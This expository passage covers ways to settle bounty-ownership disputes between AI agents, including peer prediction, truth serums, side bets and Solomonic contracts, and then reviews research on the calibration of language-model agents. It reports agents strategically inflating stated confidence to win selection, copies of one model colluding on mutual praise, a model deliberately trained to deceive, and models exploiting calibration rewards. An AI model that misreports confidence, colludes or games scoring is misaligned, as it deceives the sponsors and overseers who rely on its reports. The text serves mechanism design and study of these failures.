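Some disputes will never be judged. If the sponsor has deleted the logs, no audit can show whose patch fixed the bug, so the agents have no future verdict to bet on. The designer then needs another way to settle the dispute. Other agents may have seen enough of the work to judge it. The claimants' evidence may be related, so that one claimant's report helps predict another's. Or the claimants themselves may know who the owner is, even though nobody else can find out.

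### Letting the other agents judge

De Clippel and colleagues start from the saying that nobody is a good judge of his own cause. Under their rules, each agent judges only the others' relative shares, and its report doesn't affect its own share. If one division fits all the reports, the rules select it. The agents don't report probabilities of ownership, so the method suits cases where several agents each did part of the work.

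It doesn't work for two agents, because A would have nobody to compare B with. With three agents, the only possible rule gives A a share of

1 / (1 + b + c),

where b is B's share as a multiple of A's, in C's opinion, and c is C's share as a multiple of A's, in B's opinion. Suppose B thinks A deserves twice as much as C, C thinks A deserves twice as much as B, and A thinks B and C deserve the same. A gets 50 units out of 100, and the others get 25 each. If A instead reports that B deserves three times as much as C, A still gets 50, but B gets 30 and C gets 16.7. The remaining 3.3 units go to nobody.

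No other rule is possible. Whatever B and C report, A could make one report that fits theirs, and the rule would then have to give A its share in the division all three support. Since A's report can't affect A's share, A must get that amount whatever it reports. The same reasoning fixes the shares of B and C. De Clippel and colleagues see one advantage in losing the remainder when reports conflict, because the loss gives agents who can talk beforehand a shared reason to agree.

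A group of four agents can keep the remainder. The rule divides the item into four equal parts and gives what is left of each part to a different agent. It ignores that agent's opinions when calculating the other three agents' shares of the part, so no agent can enlarge its own remainder.

For example, suppose four agents worked on the 100-unit bounty. A, B and C all think that the contributions of A, B, C and D were in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2 to 1, although each reports only on the other three. D thinks that A, B and C deserve the same. In the part where A takes the remainder, B's share is

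1 / (1 + 1.155 + 1 + 0.333) = 28.7%.

The four terms are the contributions of B, A, C and D as multiples of B's. C puts A's contribution at 4/3 of B's and D puts it equal to B's, so the second term is the geometric mean of 4/3 and 1, which is 1.155. Because the rule ignores A's estimates here, only D can compare C with B, and only C can compare D with B.

| Part in which the remainder goes to | A's share | B's share | C's share | D's share |
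|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35.8% | 28.7% | 25.5% | 10% |
| B | 32.1% | 31.1% | 26.8% | 10% |
| C | 33.8% | 31.7% | 24.4% | 10% |
| D | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Whole bounty | 35.4 units | 30.4 units | 24.2 units | 10 units |

If D had agreed with the others, the agents would have received 40, 30, 20 and 10 units. Because D disagrees, A gets 4.6 units less, and most of those units go to C. D gets 10 units whatever it reports.

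Carvalho and Larson's peer-evaluation mechanism is simpler: each agent distributes a fixed number of points among the others. It always hands out the whole reward, even with three agents, but it doesn't always produce the division that everybody supports. If all four agents agree on the ratio 4 to 3 to 2 to 1 and distribute their points accordingly, they get 37.9, 30.2, 21.0 and 10.9 units. A gets less than 40 because A's points determine how a quarter of the reward is divided, and A can't give any to itself.

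In both methods an agent neither gains nor loses by lying, so even a small reward could persuade it to lie. Suppose A and B agree to praise each other. If each gives the other all its points, their combined share under peer evaluation rises from 68.1 units to 91.3. The four-agent rule is even more vulnerable when it uses geometric means. If A and B each report that the other deserves vastly more than C and D, together they can get almost all 100 units, about 56 for A and 44 for B. In groups of six or more, the rule can use medians instead. Every comparison that affects A's share then uses at least three opinions, of which none are A's and at most one is B's, and a single extreme opinion has a limited effect on a median. The same protection applies to B's share.

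Carvalho and Larson also propose a version that penalizes false praise. Each agent predicts how the group will grade each of the others, and part of its payment depends on how well its predictions match the other agents' opinions. If A predicts an undeservedly high grade for B, A's payment falls. Carvalho and Larson prove that this deters deals between a liar and a beneficiary if prediction accuracy carries enough weight in the payment. But with n agents, that weight leaves less than 1/n of the reward to depend on the grades themselves. The sponsor also keeps any part of the reward that the agents fail to earn.

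### Scoring one report against another

When nobody can observe the truth, paying agents to agree with each other can reward false reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A reviewer has a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. Someone who has had a bad experience should still assign a 54% probability to the next reviewer having had a good one. If she is paid for matching that reviewer's report, she will report a good experience.

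Peer prediction pays each reviewer according to how well her report predicts another reviewer's report. The organiser assumes her report is honest and uses it to calculate the probability that the other reviewer had a good experience. This is 54% if she reports a bad experience and 71% if she reports a good one. The organiser then uses a proper scoring rule to score that probability against the other reviewer's report. After a bad experience, she expects a logarithmic score of −0.69 if she reports it honestly and −0.75 if she lies. She therefore does best by reporting honestly, as long as she expects the other reviewer to do the same.

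In a dispute over the bounty, the reviewers could be two agents that read the merge record and have no claim to the bounty themselves. The organiser needs to know how common each kind of evidence is and how strongly it points to the owner. Miller and colleagues would estimate these figures from past ratings, and a sponsor could use earlier disputes that it audited. If the reviewers might assume different figures, the organiser can ask for theirs too, preferably before they see the evidence.

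If the reviewers have interests of their own, the organiser can outweigh those interests by multiplying the scores. Someone then has to pay the larger amounts, but three reviewers can fund one another. For example, the organiser can score A's report against B's, B's against C's and C's against A's. A receives its own score and pays for B's. B's score depends only on what B and C report, so paying for it doesn't tempt A to lie. This arrangement is impossible with only two reviewers, because each one's report affects both scores.

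Reviewers can also reach a dishonest equilibrium by always reporting a good experience. Each then scores −0.34, which is better than the average of −0.63 from honest reporting. No reviewer gains by being the only one to report differently, and the reports contain no information. When the reviewers fund one another, the payments add up to zero, so they can't all gain this way. But even then, no reviewer has a reason to be the first to report honestly.

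### The Bayesian truth serum

With the psychologist Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), the organiser does not need to know how the evidence is distributed. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what fraction of the group will choose each answer. The score rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted and penalises inaccurate predictions. Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, give the example of an answer that half the group chooses. It scores well if the average prediction was 25% and badly if the average prediction was 75%.

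The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. Suppose a large panel of agents has read the logs in the bounty dispute, and A and B are equally likely to be the owner. Each member has found a clue that points to the true owner 70% of the time, independently of the others' clues. Members whose clues point to A expect 58% of the panel to have clues pointing to A, while the other members expect 42%. If the item is A's, 70% of the panel answers "A", but the average prediction is only about 53%. A member whose clue points to A therefore expects to score 0.07 for an honest answer and −0.22 for a dishonest one, not counting the score for its prediction.

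Experiments on people support the idea. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires that asked participants which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised participants who claimed to recognise those items, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful.

Carvalho and Larson use the method to share a reward. Each agent grades every other agent and predicts the distribution of grades that each will receive. An agent's share depends on the grades it receives, plus or minus its truth-serum scores multiplied by a constant. In their example, six agents share 1,000 units and can give a grade of 1 or 2. Agent F would get 191.8 units from the grades alone, but it ends up with 170.8. F had predicted that 80% of the group would give agent B the lower grade, and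 everybody gave B the higher one.

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes a common prior and a group so large that one agent's grade barely changes the distribution. Carvalho and Larson suggest that the number of possible grades should be at most the square root of n − 2, where n is the number of agents, so two grades require at least six agents and ten grades require at least 102. Two claimants could use the method only by recruiting a panel, which would soon cost more than a small item is worth.

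A strong incentive can also leave agents in debt. In simulations with 100 agents sharing 1,000 units, no share was negative when the constant was 50 or less, but about a quarter were negative when it was 500. The truth-serum scores add up to zero, so the sponsor doesn't have to add money, but agents with low scores may have to pay.

Because the scores sum to zero, a group can't raise its total score by agreeing on one answer. If everyone answers "A" and predicts that everyone will, each agent scores zero, which is also the average when everyone is honest. In a large group, no agent gains by deviating alone, so this pattern can persist. Carvalho and Larson leave open how to prevent an agent from selling a false grade to the agent that benefits from it.

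### Side bets between the claimants

The claimants' own evidence can replace a panel if it is correlated, meaning that what A has seen helps predict what B has seen. Miller and colleagues credit the economists Crémer and McLean, among others, with showing in the 1980s that payments based on such correlations can generally make people reveal what they know. Crémer and McLean were studying auctions, but a small example shows how the idea applies to the bounty.

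Suppose again that A and B are equally likely to be the owner. Each has one clue, which points to the true owner 70% of the time, and the clues are independent given who the owner is. The multiplicative pool gives A 84.5 units if both report clues pointing to A, 50 if their reports differ, and 15.5 if both report clues pointing to B. If A's clue points to B, A can gain 34.5 units by lying about it, whatever B reports.

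With an added side bet, A wins 90.5 units if its report matches B's and pays 125 if it doesn't. When A's clue points to B, there is a 58% chance that B's clue does too. An honest report therefore wins the bet 58% of the time, and A expects to break even. A false report wins 42% of the time, and A expects to lose 34.5 units, exactly what it would gain from the division by lying. Slightly larger stakes make honesty strictly better. B gets the same bet.

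A and B can't fund these bets themselves, because both win when their reports match and both lose when they differ. The sponsor pays out 181 units after a match, collects 250 after a mismatch, and breaks even on average if both agents are honest. Because the sponsor adds or removes money, the impossibility results for two agents dividing a fixed amount don't apply to the side bet.

The required penalty grows rapidly as the clues get weaker. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, A can gain 9.9 units by lying, but the penalty for a mismatch must be 500 units. At 51%, A can gain 2 units by lying, and the penalty must be 2,500 units. The required penalty has no upper limit as the clues weaken further, but a real agent can only lose what it owns or has deposited.

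The side bet is also easy to exploit. If A and B agree to always report clues pointing to A, they collect 181 units from the sponsor in every dispute, on top of the bounty. Either one would lose by breaking the agreement on its own, because a mismatch costs 125 units.

A and B don't need outside money if there is a third agent, C, with a clue of its own and no claim. A bets against B that its report will match C's, and B makes the same bet against A. If both agents match C, or neither does, the payments cancel. If only A matches, B pays A 215.5 units. In effect, A and B are betting on the verdict of a fallible judge. But C's report can now shift payments worth more than twice the item's value, so a claimant could pay C a bribe much larger than the bounty and still profit.

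### Tests on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without seeing any other answer and then after seeing a second participant's. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. An informative answer should make the other answers easier to predict, so the expert doesn't have to know which answer is right.

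Qiu and colleagues used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters and questions from 85 domains. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to be deceptive, then ranked answers by their peer-prediction scores and trained the model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer. This restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on peer-prediction scores also worked better than training on the verdicts of a language-model judge with either 135 million or 7 billion parameters.

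Peer prediction also did well at evaluating deceptive models. A language-model judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the gap between the expert and the participants widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. If this holds for ownership disputes, a small model could score the reports of much stronger agents.

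In theory, honesty is an equilibrium under this method, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. This improves on the product-review example, where always reporting a good experience scored highest, but it depends on the expert learning how the participants really answer. With the numbers from that example, honest reviewers would score 0.015 on average. Reviewers who always reported a good experience would score zero if the expert knew their habit, because one report would then give no information about the next. If the expert still expected honest reports, these reviewers would score 0.09.

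In the training experiment, the small expert was not fine-tuned, and the participants were four copies of one model. The training used pairs of answers ranked in advance, so the model had little chance to discover a habit that would fool the expert. The result is good evidence that truthful answers tend to score higher, but much weaker evidence that agents would stay truthful if they could experiment with their reports over thousands of disputes.

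Qiu and colleagues also relax the assumption of a common prior. They prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the participants and experts are numerous and come from the same population of beliefs, because a lie tailored to one expert's beliefs is then unlikely to work on the rest. Suppose there are two possible answers, agents' probabilities for an answer differ by a factor of at most 2.7, and a similar limit applies to how much one answer can reveal about another. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that lying gains at most 0.1 then takes about 1,300 participants and as many experts. The experiments worked with far fewer participants and experts, but the proof gives no assurance to two claimants from different developers.

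### When the claimants know the owner

In the Bible, two women each tell King Solomon that a baby is hers. Solomon orders his men to cut the child in half. One woman begs him to give the baby to the other, while the other accepts the division, and Solomon concludes that the first is the mother. His test worked because the liar gave herself away, which a more careful liar would have avoided by begging too.

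In *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes*, Gans and Holden (2022) design a procedure that also works on careful liars. They assume that both women know who the mother is, that the mother would rather let a third party raise the baby than let the liar do it, and that the liar doesn't care who gets the baby if she doesn't.

Anna and Bess both claim the baby, and Anna is the mother. Both women name the mother at the same time. If they name the same woman, she gets the baby. If they disagree, both pay a small fine, and the judge lets one of them, picked at random, change her answer. If she now agrees with the other woman, the judge gives the baby to the woman they both named and refunds the other woman's fine. If she still disagrees, a third party gets the baby.

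Suppose Bess names herself. If the judge has picked Anna, Anna won't change her answer, because that would give the baby to Bess, so a third party gets the baby. If the judge has picked Bess, she can't get the baby, because Anna has named herself. Either way, Bess pays a fine and doesn't get the baby, so she does better to name Anna from the start. The fine can be tiny, and nobody ends up paying it. It would have to be larger if Bess were spiteful enough to pay to keep the baby from Anna.

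Gans and Holden apply the idea to front-running on blockchains. An agent that has earned a payment sends its proof of the work to the network, where it is briefly visible before it enters the permanent record. A bot can copy the proof, substitute its own address, and pay a higher fee to get recorded first. The equivalent in the patch dispute is a third agent copying A's patch and submitting it as its own.

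Gans and Holden's remedy is a clause in the payment contract. The contract collects claims for a set period, which was 60 seconds in their Ethereum implementation. If there is only one claim, the contract pays it. If there are two, it gives one claimant the chance to withdraw. If that claimant withdraws, the other gets the money. Otherwise, the contract destroys the money or sends it to a third party. The true owner never withdraws, because that would pay a thief. A copier therefore can't win and loses its transaction fee, so it has no reason to claim. A later version of the paper extends this approach to domain name disputes and impersonation on Twitter (Gans and Holden, November 2022).

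This is the only one of these mechanisms that works for two claimants without a sponsor's money, a panel or a neutral third agent. It needs only a contract that can carry out the threat. Software agents are well suited to it because they can commit in advance, when they submit a claim, to standing firm. False claimants also gain little by working together or using many names, because they can't get the money while the true owner remains among the claimants. They could succeed if network trouble kept the owner's claim out.

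A rival can misuse the threat by filing a false claim to destroy A's 100 units for the price of a transaction fee. A sponsor could also file a false claim to avoid paying, so the contract must never return the money to the sponsor.

The mechanism fails in the dispute between A and B because neither knows who the owner is. Suppose the contract gives A the chance to withdraw, and A gets nothing whether it withdraws or stands firm. If A withdraws, B gets the money, and A believes there is a 70% chance that B is the wrong agent. If A dislikes a wrong payment as much as it values a right one, it stands firm. B would do the same, because it believes there is a 60% chance that it is the owner. The contract then destroys the 100 units although both agents have been honest, and even an equal split would have been better for both.

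It doesn't help much if the agents expect any contested claim to end with the money destroyed. Suppose filing a claim costs 1 unit. Each agent then wants to claim only if the other won't. If they care only about their own units, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each claiming 99% of the time, whatever its credence. The contract destroys the bounty in about 98% of disputes, and neither agent expects to gain anything.

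### Collusion between copies of one model

Copies of one model might be able to collude without communicating, trusting each other or sharing the proceeds, as human colluders usually must. Suppose A and B are copies, and each has to judge the other under impartial division or peer evaluation. A can reason that B has the same instructions and will probably reach the same conclusion. If A concludes that it should praise B, it can expect praise in return. An agent that cares only about its own share would normally have no reason to give such praise, but it may have one if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do.

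Copies of a model can also agree by accident. If the model tends to favour the claimant named first in the record, two copies will make matching reports regardless of the evidence, and peer prediction will reward them for it. *Collective Revelation* notes that truth-serum results typically assume that independent random events determine each agent's belief. Copies that read the same log violate this assumption.

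Miller and colleagues suggest comparing each report with another chosen at random after all the reports are in. This makes it hard for two particular agents to arrange a match, but it doesn't prevent matches that come from a habit shared by all copies of a model. A designer could instead score each agent only against agents built on other models. That should help, but only partly, since Kota found that even models from different companies often made the same mistakes.

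Too much agreement can also be a warning sign. In the example with 70% clues, honest reports should match in about 29 of 50 disputes, and would rarely match in more than 36. If two agents match in all 50, they are almost certainly relying on something they share, which could be a habit, a secret agreement, or an informative log that the designer didn't know both had read. The designer can't tell which from the reports alone. Miller and colleagues would send suspicious cases to an outside expert, but that works only if some evidence of what happened still exists.

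## Do language-model agents state probabilities that can be relied on?

Scored bets and peer prediction can give an agent a reason to state its credence, but they can't make that credence accurate. A language model that states 0.7 may also act as if the probability were something else, and it may state a different number once money or influence depends on the answer.

### How accurate are the numbers?

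Language models have usually been overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their preferred answers a probability of 88%, and 79% of those answers were correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of success when the true chance was under 10%. This pattern is a problem for disputes because agents need a rule for dividing an item only in the hard cases, where the evidence doesn't plainly show who owns it.

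By mid-2026 the best models did about as well as a careful person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among four answers and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

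Some of the newest models err in the other direction. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about how land has changed over four decades of satellite images. Some questions need only a calculation from recorded data, while others need a map.

| Model | Calculation: average stated | Calculation: correct | Map: average stated | Map: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 94.9% | 82% | 87.4% |
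| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 94.2% | 63% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 91.8% | 91% | 66.1% |

When two agents divide an item, understating a probability is as harmful as overstating it. On the map questions, Opus 5.5 states probabilities 16 points too low and Gemini 3 Flash states them 25 points too high. If agents built on these two models made the same errors about ownership, the linear pool would move about 20 of the 100 units to the Gemini agent, even though neither agent was trying to gain anything.

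A model's calibration on one task is also a poor guide to its calibration on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to match anonymous answers to their authors. GPT-4o's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 60 points, while for GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two years later, the gap was one point. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions, GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band. It stated 98% on average and was right 81% to 83% of the time. A sponsor that wants to correct an agent's ownership claims therefore needs a record of that agent's past ownership claims.

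Developers rarely publish even general calibration figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports for nine recent model families and found that none reported calibration.

### Claims about the agent's own work

In the dispute over the bounty, each agent has to judge a patch it wrote. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this situation. In that study, agents wrote patches for 100 programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then read each patch and estimated the probability that it worked. The second agent could explore the code but couldn't run the tests.

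The reviewers were far too optimistic. Those built on GPT-5.2 Codex gave patches an average 73% probability of working, but only 35% worked. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. The estimates also barely distinguished working patches from failed ones. In a random pair with one of each, the working patch got the higher estimate 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

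Rescaling corrects the calibration of an agent's estimates, but it doesn't help the agent tell its good patches from its bad ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, measured within bands of similar estimates. Rescaling GPT's estimates to fit its results cut this error from 0.42 to 0.01. But if an agent can hardly tell good patches from bad, its rescaled estimates will nearly all be close to 35%, and two such agents would split almost every bounty equally.

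Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate helped somewhat. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line change an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave it 25%. The patch had failed. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. However, GPT lowered its estimates for good and bad patches by nearly the same amount, so it had become more cautious but no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed patches, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. The bug hunt cost 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review. In a dispute over a 32-cent payment on x402, it would cost more than the payment itself.

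Those models date from late 2025, but the problem persists in later work. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) had eight models control simulated or physical tasks and then judge whether they had succeeded. Their calibration errors ranged from 9% to 35%, generally because they were overconfident. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks put their chance of success at 77% on average, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end they had lowered their confidence to 65%, which was still much too high.

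Two agents can also state the same number when one is far more capable than the other. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks before starting. The large open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points, and two small models by 22 to 41 points. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. If both had claimed a bounty for that task with these numbers, all the pooling rules would have divided it equally.

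A model can have low calibration error on its own work even if it can't tell which of its answers are good. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) had models write research-level proofs and state how confident they were in each. Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about two points, but the checker accepted only about 2% of its proofs. Stating 2% every time would give a similarly low error without identifying any good proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol did better at one setting, where 15.6% of its proofs were accepted, though its calibration error was higher, at 4.3 points.

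Models seem to be overconfident partly because the answers they judge are their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same wording appeared either as the model's own earlier message or as part of the user's message. When the models gave a percentage, it was on average 18 points higher if the answer appeared to be their own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

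These are older models, so the size of the bias may have changed. The remedy is easy to apply, since presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. A protocol for disputes could likewise start a fresh conversation and show the agent both patches under neutral labels. The agent would lose its context from writing its patch, unless the protocol put that into the record for both sides.

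All these studies test stated probabilities that a piece of work succeeded. Deciding whose work succeeded requires a comparison, so an error that affects both claims equally may do less harm than the raw figures suggest.

### Training models to know when they are right

Ordinary training does little to make a model calibrated. If the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the probability it states has no effect on its reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that such a reward reflects only accuracy and should be expected to make a model overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

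The obvious remedy is to make a proper scoring rule part of the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a method from Damani and colleagues at MIT, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer. Suppose the model has a probability p of being right and states q. Its expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The model's expected reward is highest when the probability it states, q, equals its chance of being right, p. The reward is then p², so it still rises as the model becomes more accurate. Under a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of zero, which would earn 0. The Brier penalty never makes a deliberately wrong answer the better choice, because p² can't be negative.

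Recent versions of this method have produced modest gains. *SanSi* (2026) rewards a decision model with 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability it gave to that choice. On average, this pushes the model toward a better Brier score. In each of three training runs, calibration error was 0.006 to 0.029 lower than with ordinary supervised training, and accuracy was similar. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines a Brier reward with confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploited some such rewards on practical datasets, so the rewards need careful design.

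Agents would need separate calibration training for ownership claims. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier calibration training dealt with single answers, not with whether an agent would eventually complete a long task. A developer would also need disputes in which the true owner is known. It could create them by running two agents on tasks with hidden tests, or collect them from a sponsor's audits.

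### Do models act on the numbers they state?

A model can be calibrated and still leave out part of what it knows. Suppose that whenever agent A states a 0.7 probability that it owns a disputed item, it may also pay a small fee to have a judge look at the case. If 0.7 summarises everything A knows about who owns the item, A should own it equally often whether or not it pays. But suppose A pays half the time, and owns the item in 80% of the disputes where it pays and 60% of those where it doesn't. A is calibrated, because it owns the item in 70% of these disputes overall, but its decision to pay provides information about ownership that its stated probability doesn't.

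*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test of conditional independence. Among cases with the same stated probability, knowing the agent's action should not help predict the truth. The test doesn't require knowing the agent's preferences or assuming that it always makes the best choice. It does assume that those preferences depend only on the agent's action and the true state, not directly on the evidence.

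Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. In one conversation, a model read a case and stated the probability that the patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, it read the same case and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Using separate conversations kept the stated number from influencing the decision.

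All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the patient's true condition from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. Adding the action reduced the squared error by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only by about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. For the strongest models, the stated probability therefore contains most of the information behind the decision. The reduction was larger on some tasks, such as heart disease, where it was 10% even for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't make the models pass.

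Passing the test wouldn't prove that an agent's stated probability guides its decisions. An agent that states random numbers and takes random actions would pass, because its actions carry no information. So Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a higher stated probability moved the models toward actions suited to a patient who has the condition. It clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever. The other six were inconclusive.

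An agent could pass both tests while lying, as long as its actions fit the lie. The tests suit a model that has no reason to mislead anyone, which fits the medical tasks better than a dispute over money. A sponsor could still use the same idea to collect extra evidence easily, by recording which claims an agent chooses to contest as well as the probabilities it states. But the agent might start choosing strategically once it learned that its choices affected its share.

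Yamin and colleagues also told the models, in some prompts, that their answers would be scored by squared error. This changed the probabilities stated by GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 no more than asking the same question again did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's much more. Describing a proper scoring rule to a model therefore does not guarantee better answers, though these tasks gave the models no incentive to misreport their probabilities even without the rule.

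### What happens when confidence brings influence?

Zhou and colleagues studied models that did have a reason to lie. Their main experiment used six agents, two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each of 200 web-search queries, every agent offered material and stated how likely it was to be relevant. The coordinator used the material from the two most confident agents.

A cutoff of this kind can reward small lies. An agent that gets selected by overstating its credence by d gains whenever the benefit of selection exceeds the weight on its Brier score multiplied by d². To deter an overstatement of 0.1, the weight must be at least 100 times the benefit, and an agent close enough to the cutoff would still gain by lying.

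Zhou and colleagues recorded each agent's initial confidence, then kept its contribution fixed and asked the same model for its confidence again under three conditions. In the neutral condition, nothing depended on the stated confidence. In the second, the agent benefited from being selected, and in the third it also received a Brier score.

| Condition | Average rise compared with neutral | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
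|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit from selection | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit and Brier score | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The agents had no payoff calculator or training in this game, but nearly all that could gain by crossing the cutoff did so. The Brier score restrained them more than the theory predicts. Zhou and colleagues had set both the benefit of selection and the weight of the score to 1, so almost any lie that got an agent selected increased its payoff.

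Some of this restraint probably came from agents that failed to work out which number had the highest expected payoff. In a second experiment, each agent could consult a tool that listed the expected payoff of every number it was allowed to state. Under the same Brier score, 75.3% of eligible agents now crossed the cutoff. More capable agents, or agents with long experience of the same rule, may work this out without a tool.

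In the neutral condition, where nothing was at stake, an agent's second stated probability still differed from its first by an average of 0.185. In the running example, a change of that size in A's report would shift about nine units under the linear pool, far more than the half unit that separates the linear and logarithmic pools. Asking each agent several times in fresh conversations and averaging its answers would reduce this noise with little extra effort.

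### Removing the benefit of selection

Zhou and colleagues test two remedies. The first, compensated scoring, follows Boutilier's 2011 proposal. Suppose two agents, A and B, compete for one place, worth 1 to the agent that gets it. B states 0.6. A's credence is 0.5, but A considers stating 0.61, just enough to win. With only a Brier score, A would gain 1 from the place and lose an expected 0.11², or about 0.012, in score.

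Under compensated scoring, the coordinator charges the selected agent the full benefit of selection, so A would gain 1 from winning and pay 1. After an audit, the coordinator pays A its Brier score with the usual 1/e weighting. A's net payoff therefore depends only on the score, and lying lowers it by 0.012 on average.

That is a small penalty for a lie that changes who is selected. The second remedy, audited pivot scoring, adds two more payments:

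- The selected agent earns credit if an audit finds its contribution relevant. A would expect 0.5 from this.
- The selected agent pays for the contribution it displaced, valued at the other agent's report. A would pay 0.6 for displacing B.

A would therefore lose 0.1 by taking the place, on top of the 0.012 from its score. If its credence were 0.7, it would expect 0.7 in credit and pay 0.6, so it would expect to gain 0.1 by winning honestly. The two new payments alone would make A willing to be honest, but they wouldn't give it a reason to report exactly 0.5, because any report below 0.6 would leave B in place and pay A the same. The Brier score makes 0.5 strictly better than those other reports.

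With the payoff tool, both remedies greatly reduced the share of eligible agents that crossed the cutoff, from 75.3% to 2.1% under compensated scoring and 0.8% under audited pivot scoring. Compensated scoring led to the same selection that honest reports would have produced in 92.5% of queries, compared with 85.5% for audited pivot scoring. Audited pivot scoring gave slightly better Brier scores, and its larger penalties help when agents calculate badly. When Zhou and colleagues used a program to choose each agent's report and added errors to its payoff estimates, the selection was wrong in 11.2% of cases under audited pivot scoring and 18.6% under compensated scoring.

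These results show that models usually choose a number with a high payoff when a table shows each number's payoff. The tool calculated those payoffs from the agent's own initial confidence, which the agent could also see. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either remedy on models without the tool, so it is unclear whether an agent that only read the rules would be as honest.

Both remedies also require the coordinator to know how much an agent benefits from being selected. In simulations where the coordinator misjudged this benefit by 5%, the share of cases that reproduced the honest selection fell from 100% to 46.5% with audited pivot scoring and to about 15% with compensated scoring. Infrequent audits also make payments more variable. At an audit rate of 10%, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web-search task and 30 times as high in a second task, diagnosing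 database faults. More than half of the cases had no audit.

Zhou and colleagues list further limits. They assume that agents care only about the current round and are indifferent to risk. They leave collusion, balanced budgets and benefits outside the coordinator's control to later work. They also treat an agent's initial confidence as its belief, although nobody can observe the belief directly.

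### Why a bounty is harder than a place in the queue

A coordinator can cancel the benefit agents get from being selected, because it wants good contributions and still gets them when selection is worth nothing to the agents. In an ownership dispute, that benefit is the disputed item itself, so cancelling it leaves a division that ignores the agents' reports. Dividing the 100 units equally and keeping the scores would recreate half-plus-bet.

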